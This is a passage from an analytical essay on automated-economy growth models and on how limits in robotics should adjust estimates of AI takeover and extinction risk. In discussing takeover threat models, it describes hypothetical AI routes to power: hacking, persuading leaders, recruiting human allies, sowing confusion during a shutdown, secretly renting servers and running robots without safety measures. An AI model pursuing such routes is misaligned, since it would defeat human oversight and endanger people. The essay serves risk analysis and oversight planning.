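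Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Companies have no reason to build many more factories when there is nobody to staff them. Binder's calculation requires no inventions beyond robots and AI that can take over the jobs.

The automated economy would start small, however, and the existing economy would have to build the first part of it. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind Binder's article, models this start. Let g be the growth rate of the automated part, v the capital it needs for each dollar of yearly output, and s the share of the existing economy's output that investors put into it each year. If the existing economy stays the same size, total output has doubled after

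t = ln(1 + g × v ÷ s) ÷ g

For example, if g is 0.65 a year and v is 1.5, the first doubling takes about 4.6 years when investors commit 5% of output, 3.7 years at 10%, and 2.7 years at 20%. Doubling the investment shortens that time by only about a year because most of the growth comes from the automated part copying itself.

In Binder's more detailed simulation, total output also takes several years to double, and robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. That is not wildly different from Epoch AI's range, though the methods are very different. The boom would probably bring more people into factories at first, because robots would still be scarce and their makers would be competing for every available worker.

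### Mines, power and building time

An ore shortage would slow a real automated economy much less than the toy one. In the toy economy, growth would fall from 50% a year to 27.5% if each steelworker robot made only half as much steel, because 60% of the robots make steel. Mining is only about 1% of output in the real economy. If mining became ten times harder, an automated economy would have to devote about 9% of its effort to it and would grow roughly 8% more slowly.

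That argument works for materials that become more expensive but remain available. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Manufacturers would use less gold as its price rose, but they would have to redesign some electronics. A material's share of costs also doesn't show how much it could delay production. If a mine takes eight years to open, every product that depends on its ore is delayed, even if the ore accounts for a thousandth of the price.

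Oil is the only resource Binder expects to run short. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Electricity generation would also grow slowly at first. In Binder's simulation, it takes about four years to double, then another two to double again.

Construction delays matter more than the price of ore. Suppose an economy would double every year if new factories worked instantly, so that g₀ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If everything it builds takes L years to come into use, it grows at a rate g that satisfies

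g = g₀ × e^(−g × L)

A delay of six months raises the doubling time to about 1.3 years, and a delay of two years raises it to exactly two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gets a doubling time of about 1.1 years by assuming six months for buildings and five weeks for equipment, with factories running at emergency rates. Six months is about as fast as China builds factories now. An economy that built at Western speeds would grow considerably more slowly, unless robots working day and night could shorten construction.

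### The last few tasks

Robots may learn some of the jobs late or never. Binder thinks this would delay growth less than people expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers. At one doubling a year, that takes a little over four years, and by then the robots might have learned the last task too.

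Many economists would stress the limit more than the 20-fold growth. In the model of Jones and Tonetti, every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that long-run growth can become ten times faster only if production or research is fully automated. Physical work could remain unautomated. In a numerical example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), AI takes over all cognitive work after 11.5 years, but workers still earn about half of all income for decades because the economy needs them for physical tasks.

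These models don't really contradict Binder, because growth can be explosive for four years and then hit a limit. An industrial base 20 times larger would change the world whatever happened next. But Binder's 20-fold figure assumes that freed workers can do whatever work is left. An office worker can learn to load a machine in a day, but if the remaining task is repairing lithography equipment, a shortage of people with the skills may limit production long before it has grown 20-fold.

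Governments could also ban the robots. Binder doubts that a ban would last, because a country that allowed them would soon be much richer and better armed than one that didn't. He argues that slow adoption would delay growth by only a few years. Starship's delivery robots took years to spread even after they worked, which suggests that the delay could be ten years.

### Can AI run the machines?

Epoch AI, Todd, Forethought and Binder all assume robots that can do the work. Only Binder argues at length that progress in AI would lead to such robots. An AI that could do every remote job would need spatial reasoning, real-time control and the ability to learn as it worked, and Binder thinks operating a machine takes the same abilities. He points to the skilled work that people already do through teleoperated machines, and to amputees who farm and weld with a split hook that has two rigid fingers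 and no sense of touch.

The prosthetic hook is good evidence that a clever operator can manage with a crude tool. But its wearer can still feel resistance through the arm, and usually has another hand. And Binder notes that teleoperation was worth using only where a person couldn't go, which fits how slowly people tend to work when controlling a robot remotely.

Slow robots wouldn't necessarily overturn Binder's result. Robots and chips make up such a small part of the automated economy that even a tenfold increase in their cost would hardly change the growth rate, so companies could use ten slow robots in place of one fast one. This works for jobs that can be divided among robots, such as carrying bricks, but not when an expensive machine stands idle until one robot has finished replacing a part. If slow repairs kept all machines idle half the time, output would halve, and growth would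 more than halve because equipment would still wear out.

Robots that need human help would be a bigger problem, because building more factories wouldn't supply more helpers. If every five robots needed one person to look after them, a billion robots would need 200 million people on duty at any moment. With one person for every 1,000 robots, they would need a million.

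## How should the limits of robotics change risk estimates?

Slow progress in robotics should lower an estimate of AI risk only as far as the risk depends on robots. We can split the estimate into parts and lower only those that depend on capable robots.

### Splitting the total

A risk estimate needs a defined event and a stated period. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the risk of AI takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), where he spoke as a private citizen. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives his three-year estimate as near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps. A constant risk of 10% a year comes to only 27% over three years (1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 0.27), so the longer period explains only part of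 the gap between his figures. The rest must come from the assumption that companies take no proactive steps, or from a risk that rises each year.

The next step is to sort the ways the event could happen into three groups:

- routes that need no robots, such as hacking, or persuading leaders to hand over control
- routes that use people for the physical work
- routes that need autonomous industry, in which robots make and repair everything without people.

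A route belongs in the last group only if it would fail without autonomous industry. If people could do the work instead, slow robots wouldn't stop it. This rule puts each route in exactly one group, so the estimates for the three groups add up to the total.

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) lists three ways an AI could overcome an army: take over its weapons, build its own, or get commanders to stand down. Of these, only building weapons could require autonomous industry, and Steckler allows that an AI might persuade people to do the manufacturing instead.

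Now suppose someone puts the risk of takeover over ten years at 10%, made up of 4 percentage points for routes without robots, 3 for routes that use people and 3 for autonomous industry. (These numbers are invented to show the method.) The estimate took it for granted that robots would be ready in time, and the person now thinks there is only a one-in-three chance of that. The last part shrinks by two-thirds:

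4 + 3 + 3 × ⅓ = 8%

The result depends heavily on how the 10% is split. A split of 1, 1 and 8 points would lower the estimate to 4.7%, while a split of 7, 3 and 0 would leave it at 10%. The last part would probably be larger in an estimate of extinction than in an estimate of takeover, because an AI that kills everyone loses its human workers.

The adjustment is also valid only if the original estimate assumed faster progress in robotics. Christiano thinks there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down, and he presumably isn't counting on a large robot industry by then. Patel also reports Christiano's argument that people could have little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Lowering Christiano's 10% estimate because robotics is progressing slowly would probably count the same limit twice.

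Steckler's main argument is that takeover requires many unlikely events, so its overall probability is very low. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it even if they controlled the whole internet and power grid. A route with five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has about a 3% chance of succeeding, which is a good reason to check every step, including those that don't involve robots. But an AI needs only one route to work, so we have to multiply the probabilities of the steps within each route and then account for all the routes. The steps also aren't independent, because an AI capable enough to complete the first is more likely to complete the second.

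### What if the AI uses another route, or fixes the robots?

An AI that couldn't build an autonomous industry might work through people instead. Christiano said in a lecture that an AI could "recruit human allies" or play people with conflicting goals off against each other (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Suppose slow robots lower the risk estimate from 10% to 8%, but half of that reduction is lost because an AI could use people. The estimate would then be 9%.

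The limits of robotics should lower estimates of extinction risk more than estimates of takeover risk. An AI trying to gain power can often use people instead of robots, though each extra helper is another person who might report it. If the AI's goal is a world without people, it can use them only until it has replacements.

The one-in-three chance that robots are ready may also be the wrong number to use. It averages over futures in which AI stalls and futures in which AI becomes extremely capable. Most of the takeover risk is in the futures with extremely capable AI, which would also be best at controlling robots.

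For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that AI becomes capable of takeover within ten years. In those futures robots are ready 80% of the time, and in the others about 13%. The overall chance that robots are ready is still one in three (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.13 ≈ 0.33). But only the futures with capable AI contribute to the risk, so the last part should shrink by a fifth instead of two-thirds, from 3 points to 2.4.

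| Assumption | No robots | People | Autonomous industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10% |
| Slow robotics cuts the last part by two-thirds | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8% |
| As above, but half of the blocked risk moves to people | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9% |
| Capable AI usually solves robot control | 4 | 3 | 2.4 | 9.4% |
| As above, and half of the blocked risk moves to people | 4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 9.7% |

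The 80% is the most debatable number here. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* criticizes most accounts of an intelligence explosion for assuming that powerful AI would "solve robotics" without specifying what it would have to solve. An AI could write better control software quickly, but reasoning alone couldn't make a joint last three years. However, Epoch AI notes that software has often made up for poor hardware, as when Physical Intelligence's robots did high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

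The length of the period also matters. New robot factories take months or years to build, so over a single year even an AI with perfect control software would have little more than the robots that already exist, and 80% would be far too high. Over ten years, 80% seems reasonable, but only if control is the main obstacle.

### A later danger or a smaller one?

If an estimate of risk over the next ten years falls from 10% to 8%, that could mean that some of the danger has gone, or that it now comes after the ten years. Forethought points out that many routes to takeover depend on new physical infrastructure under AI control, so faster industrial growth would let an AI overthrow humanity sooner. By the same reasoning, slower growth would delay a takeover.

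Suppose robots become good enough at the end of year 7, and autonomous industry then adds 1 percentage point of risk a year. The total risk over ten years is 3 points. If the robots arrive two years late, only year 10 counts and the risk falls to 1 point, which is the two-thirds cut from the example. But over 12 years the risk is 3 points again, so the delay makes people safer only if something useful happens in those two years.

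If each extra year of safety work made the later danger 10% smaller, two years would reduce the 3 points to about 2.4 (3 × 0.9^2). The delay would then lower long-run risk by about 0.6 of a point, much less than the 2 points it seemed to remove. Risks that don't need robots would continue in the meantime, because a delay in robotics doesn't delay AI.

Slow progress in robotics mainly gives people leverage over AI. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* argues that an AI undermines its own survival if it harms the people who maintain it. As long as AI depends on those people, technicians can refuse to work, and governments can close a data centre knowing that the AI can't build another by itself. A failed takeover attempt would also warn people while they still had time to act.

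Timothy B. Lee, replying to readers of Understanding AI, thinks that an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers still couldn't secretly build a robot army. A large factory would need permits, local officials would want to meet the chief executive, and recruits would work out what they were making. Building on a deserted island would avoid the officials, but the AI would first have to build a port and an airport there, and governments would notice the deliveries. His argument applies much less to a robot industry that governments and investors want.

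### How people could waste the time

Poor security at AI companies could use up the delay. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's view that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got far enough into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic to extract most of their algorithmic work. If the companies slowed down for safety, a rival could steal their methods and carry on. He thinks they should stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed this, which would take months, possibly six to 12. A two-year delay would be long enough, but only if the companies used it to fix their security.

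Governments could also give up their leverage. A country that had handed its power grid to an AI couldn't easily threaten to cut off the electricity. Lee thinks the right response to the danger is not to let AI control weapons or other key infrastructure, but he admits that people may lack the discipline.

Leverage also depends on people agreeing to use it. Christiano warned in his lecture that an AI could create confusion during a shutdown, so that ordinary people couldn't tell whether AI, the government or a technology company was causing the problem. Power-station staff who thought their government was staging a coup might keep the servers running.

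Building large numbers of robots before anyone can control them well would also waste the delay. If poor control holds robots back, a software update could end the delay, and the AI would then be able to use every robot already in service. If the problem is instead that joints wear out, the delay would end more gradually and with much more warning, as companies replaced old machines with better ones.

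People may not notice when they lose their leverage over AI. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work of sustaining AI, a few people still help, and nobody is sure whether those people are replaceable. She argues against waiting until AI is obviously self-sufficient to put safety measures in place.

One of Understanding AI's readers suggested keeping some leverage by requiring repair robots to take orders only from an on-site operator, who could control up to ten of them. Another reader replied that inspectors would struggle to detect a hidden wireless connection but could easily see whether a robot had human-level dexterity. A ban on dexterous robots would therefore be easier to enforce, but it would cost the economy far more.

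### What can sales tell us about an AI's options?

Companies buy few general-purpose robots because the robots don't yet save enough money. An AI seeking power could have other reasons to use them, so weak sales don't prove that robots would be useless to it.

Suppose a robot costs $10 an hour to run and takes ten hours to do what a person does in one. That work costs $100, so a company that can hire someone for $30 an hour won't buy the robot. But at that price, an AI with $1 billion a year could buy the equivalent of 10 million hours of human work, about as much as 5,000 full-time employees do, and the robots would never report it to the police. It would still need people or other robots to repair the machines.

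Some commercial obstacles wouldn't affect a hostile AI. Agility's humanoid has needed a fenced work area to protect employees, but an AI that didn't care about injuries wouldn't need the fence. Certification and liability insurance would matter to it only while it was pretending to be an ordinary business.

Lee is generally sceptical but accepts part of this argument. In his debate with Cotra, he said that if an AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could manage with robots that broke down every week and "just constantly repair or replace them". He thinks it would need far more than a thousand, though.

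To run an industry for years, robots would have to meet much the same standard of reliability that customers demand. If ten stages of production depend on one another and each works 90% of the time, with independent failures, all ten work at once only 35% of the time (0.9^10). Stockpiles can cover some interruptions, since a wafer plant can store a few months of quartz. But a chip factory can't store months of electricity, and a long power cut can ruin the wafers it is processing.

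The different parts of the commercial record therefore deserve different weights.

| What the record shows | Short project by a power-seeking AI | Industry that runs for years without people |
|---|---|---|
| Robots are expensive | Weak evidence against it, if the AI has money | Moderate, because robots have to supply the labour and materials for their own replacements |
| Robots are slow | Weak, unless there is a deadline | Moderate, because it needs more robots |
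| Robots break often | Weak, if spares last until the end | Strong |
| Robots need human help | Moderate, because helpers may talk | Decisive while it lasts |

Sales can also lag behind what robots can do. A customer may spend a year on a pilot and another on safety approval, while the software improves every few months. An AI might control existing robots better than any current product does. Published successes, however, overstate what robots can do, because they come from sites and tasks that suited the robot.

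### Late robots and early AI

Forecasters have been wrong about machines in both directions. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by about 2010. Both predictions appear in the *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts. Because the site leaves out forecasts that came true, it can't show how often forecasters are too optimistic. But driverless taxis and delivery robots, on which Lee bases his scepticism, also suggest that forecasters are too optimistic.

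Recent forecasts about software have erred in the opposite direction, mostly by expecting too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who expected the slowest progress. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

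Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction for when AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd's examples are mostly benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, and none is a forecast about robots. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. So AI can beat most forecasts of what it can do on a computer while the physical economy changes about as slowly as people expected. AI 2027 has been one of the most accurate scenarios so far, with events moving 70 to 90% as fast as it described, but its robot boom isn't due until 2028.

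Time horizons have the same limitation. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in the original results from METR, a research organisation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results in November with longer, more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. But these are largely software tasks, and models did worse on the ones that needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

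Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that the fastest gains have come on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which suits training by trial and error, and that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. Robot tasks fall between these two groups. A camera can check whether a towel is folded, but each attempt takes a minute and wears the gripper, while a computer can run thousands of coding attempts in that minute. An AI's ability to finish a coding task that takes a person a day therefore doesn't show that it could run a robot unaided for a day.

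Faster AI research could still help robots. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks AI has already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, and that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Better training methods would probably also improve robot control. They would help less with what can only be learned from years of use, such as when a joint will fail.

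A forecaster can expect rapid progress in robots without expecting everything else to follow quickly. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, but his median date for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20% chance that AI becomes better than any human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029. He doubts that AI systems could keep improving themselves very far without more computing power and data. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, puts the chance of the intelligence explosion above 50%.

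### Putting the disagreement into numbers

These forecasts can replace the invented one-in-three chance. Suppose the 3 points for autonomous industry rested on Cotra's forecast that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, taken here as 55%. Lee's forecast of under 10% within 20 years might mean about 4% within ten. Someone who switched completely from Cotra to Lee would reduce the 3 points to 0.2 (3 × 4/55) and the total to 7.2%. Someone who gave them equal weight would use about 30%, which would reduce the 3 points to 1.6 and the total to 8.6%.

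Someone who completely agrees with Lee about robots would therefore lower this estimate by less than a third, because 7 of the 10 percentage points don't depend on autonomous industry. To argue for a total of 1%, they would also have to show that hacking, persuasion and human helpers wouldn't work.

Giving equal weight to Todd's findings and to the history of robots arriving late seems a reasonable starting point. Todd's findings give good reason to expect robot control to improve sooner than most people think, and 2026's results with unfamiliar tasks support that. The history is better evidence about wear, repair and the number of machines in use, which software forecasts don't cover. Self-sufficient AI needs all of these, including control, so its timing depends on whichever comes last.

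### Signs that should change the estimate

New evidence should move the estimate most when it bears on something an autonomous industry couldn't do without.

| Sign | Raises the risk from autonomous industry | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per hour at new sites | They become rare at many sites absent from training | They become rare only where the robot has trained |
| Time between repairs, and who does them | Robots run for thousands of hours, or replace one another's joints | Technicians still have to repair them every few hundred hours |
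| Repeat orders without subsidies | Customers finish a pilot and buy a large fleet at full price | Sales depend on grants, investors or the makers' own factories |
| People needed per unit of chip output | The number falls quickly, counting suppliers and power stations | It stays flat as production grows |
| Orders for precise gears and hand parts | Suppliers build new factories for them | Suppliers have spare capacity |

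The rate of human intervention shows how many people a fleet of robots still needs. The rate at new sites matters most, because an AI building its own industry would constantly send robots to places where none had worked before.

If chip production grew tenfold with the same workforce, the number of people per chip would fall by 90%, but AI would still depend on just as many people. We would also need to know whether a smaller industry could run with fewer people. Nobody can track this indicator properly until someone maps the whole stack, as Cotra has proposed.

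Orders for parts give the earliest warning of large-scale robot deployment, because the factories that make components such as gears have to be built before the robots. Demonstration videos and sales of humanoids to theme parks should count for very little. Epoch AI and the prediction platform Metaculus have published forecasting questions about robotics, so people can record their predictions in advance.

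The size of the update depends on how much more likely the sign is if robots really are close to being ready. Take the person who gives a 30% chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years, and suppose they are watching for large repeat orders by the end of 2028. They think the orders have a 60% chance of appearing if robots are on course and a 20% chance if they aren't. If the orders appear, Bayes' rule raises the 30% to 56%:

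0.3 × 0.6 ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56

The total risk then rises from 8.6% back to about 10%. If the orders don't appear, the chance falls to about 18% and the total risk to 8%.

The other 7 points should depend on different warning signs. Cotra suggests that an AI trying to take over in the near future would take steps towards greater self-sufficiency, and that people could watch for those steps. Catching an AI agent secretly renting servers, recruiting helpers or trying to control a power supply should raise the estimate a great deal, even if robots still struggled to handle towels.
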